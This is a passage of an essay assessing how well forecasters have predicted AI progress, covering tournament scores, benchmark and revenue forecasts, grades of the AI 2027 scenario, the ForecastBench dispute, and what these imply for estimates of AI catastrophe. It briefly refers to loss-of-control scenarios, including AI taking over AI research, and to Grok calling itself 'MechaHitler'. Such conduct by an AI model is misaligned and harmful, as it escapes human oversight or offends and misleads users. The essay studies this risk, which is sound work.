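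Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This is mildly encouraging for models that extrapolate trends in AI. Forecasts of disaster are harder to score against such rules, because a rule that always predicts no change will do very well until a disaster happens.

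The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The accuracy score combines forecasts about AI, hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so it could hide a relationship between accuracy about AI and beliefs about AI risk. But these data give no reason to prefer either the sceptics' or the concerned experts' estimates.

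### Forecasts made since late 2024

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey about 2025. The respondents were unusually worried about AI and expected it to advance quickly. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for a test of software repairs (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low for a test of hacking (62% against 82%). They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the total reached $30.4 billion.

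People in this survey who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will replace human workers, because they disagree about how much the benchmarks measure.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups. Some came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

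| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
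| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | Solution published in September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most, but he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a maths problem by the end of 2027.

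Todd attributes many of these errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the 2024 speed-up in AI progress would last. Todd's forecasts often fell between the slower and faster trends, but the faster trend continued. The six misses in the table are therefore not independent, and a group that guessed right about the trend could look skilled on all of them. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

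### How AI 2027 has held up

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario made enough specific predictions for people to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the group estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, changes that take 13 months in the scenario take 20 months in reality.

The forecasters' accuracy varied by topic. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on the software-repair test was 74.5% in mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85%. AI's contribution to AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the group had since concluded that the scenario overestimated its starting level.

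By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace. Some of the rise may come from a change of method, because the new assessment dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the missed one on software repairs. An outside scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), counts 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. Most of the rest were just beginning to come true or couldn't yet be tested.

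This is a good record for such a detailed scenario, and Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts. Its main errors concerned how people would react. The scenario has China merging its AI projects and prioritizing computing power by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project sees no sign that this has happened. The group's biggest quantitative error was expecting much more public concern about AI. These grades don't cover the most dangerous part of the scenario, in which AI takes over AI research, because it is set in 2027.

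### How the expert panel changed its mind

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated how important AI will be to society by 2040, a question it had first answered nine months earlier. The scale runs up to 10, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more, raised their average about twice as much.

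These are modest revisions after a large surprise, and three quarters of participants moved by no more than one level. The panel also gave dates for AGI, defined in the question as AI that outperforms most professionals at almost all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel hadn't answered this question before, so we can't tell from these dates whether its timelines have shortened.

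The survey's near-term forecasts were soon out of date. The median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR had published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

### AI forecasters and the ForecastBench dispute

If AI models forecast as well as the best people, their risk estimates deserve similar attention. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares the models with people on dataset questions, which come from published series such as share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction platforms.

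In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, a trend that pointed to parity in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that a system from the company Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. It is not one of the four models behind the institute's AI risk dashboard, so the result supports the dashboard's forecasts only indirectly.

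Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to how the institute presented forecasts about the benchmark. In February the institute's blog called superforecasters the "most bullish" group because their median date for AI to beat the human score was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the blog omitted the full report's passage on why forecasters disagreed about what the milestone would mean. Many who gave early dates thought the test favoured AI because the human score came from a single round in 2024, many questions rewarded access to data, and one of the many AI systems taking part might pass by luck.

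The criticism of the presentation is largely fair. The blog mentioned that people debated the milestone's significance but left out their reasons, so a reader could easily mistake an early date for confidence in AI's judgement.

After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) added that the superforecasters in the 2024 round had worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to their method. It also raised the possibility that AI systems were copying the market prices they were shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close. These findings matter for forecasts of loss of control because no well-informed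 market price exists for an AI to copy.

Comparing AI systems with people forecasting at the same time partly answers the objection. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question in the summer 2026 round of a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, a gap far too small to be significant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

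Equal skill on ordinary questions doesn't establish equal skill on the conditional questions in a chain. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can then check a forecast of the change's effects, which is impossible in the real world.

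### What the record implies for a chain

The clearest pattern is that forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do. This supports earlier dates for the first links in a chain, but how much it changes the final forecast depends on the deadline. In the institute's 2023 study, the sceptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Raising that to 100% and keeping their later links unchanged increases their risk estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%. The effect can be much larger for a near deadline. The expert panel's median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.3% overall and 1% under rapid progress, so an expert who became sure of rapid progress might triple their estimate.

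There is too little evidence to judge how well forecasters predict the misalignment links. Forecasters in the 2025 survey gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for model autonomy. OpenAI did raise it, but the rating measures what a model can do, which is only weak evidence of what it tends to do. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 chatbots in normal use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The AI Futures Project lists a possible counterexample, in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", although users had partly prompted it.

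There is slightly more evidence about human response, and it suggests that people react less than forecasters expected. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake. If people also react less than expected to warnings about dangerous AI, the probabilities of the later links should be higher. But concern in an opinion poll is a poor guide to what governments would do in an emergency. The AI Futures Project also now doubts that it chose a good measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it did a year ago.

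### Whether short-term skill carries over

Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve within months. They find out quickly when they are wrong, and can revise a forecast as the date approaches. Someone forecasting a catastrophe in 2070 has neither advantage.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 0.1% chance when the real chance is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case the forecaster gets a better Brier score than someone who correctly said 1%. A forecaster with a long and apparently excellent record could therefore still be wrong by a factor of ten about the risk of losing control.

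The usual forecasting methods may work especially badly for AI. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one. Alexander adds that some experts don't think AI is an exception.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two AI systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. These estimates are far below the 5–20% that the AI Futures Project gives to its own plan or something like it. The post's author decided that the question was too unusual for the systems to be reliable, but acknowledged that this argument is tempting to someone who dislikes a forecast and that rejecting the first unwelcome answer looked bad.

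Despite these doubts, no better evidence exists than track records. Without them, people would have to choose between forecasters by reputation or persuasiveness, and months of argument between sceptics and concerned experts barely changed either side's estimate. The tournament participants did much better than the public, which shows that forecasting skill is real, at least over three years. A forecaster who did badly on every checkable question would need to give some other reason to trust their remaining forecasts.

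The tournament's next questions, which test longer-range forecasts, resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, both groups would have made another serious error about when advanced AI would arrive, but this would not settle which group is right about the danger.
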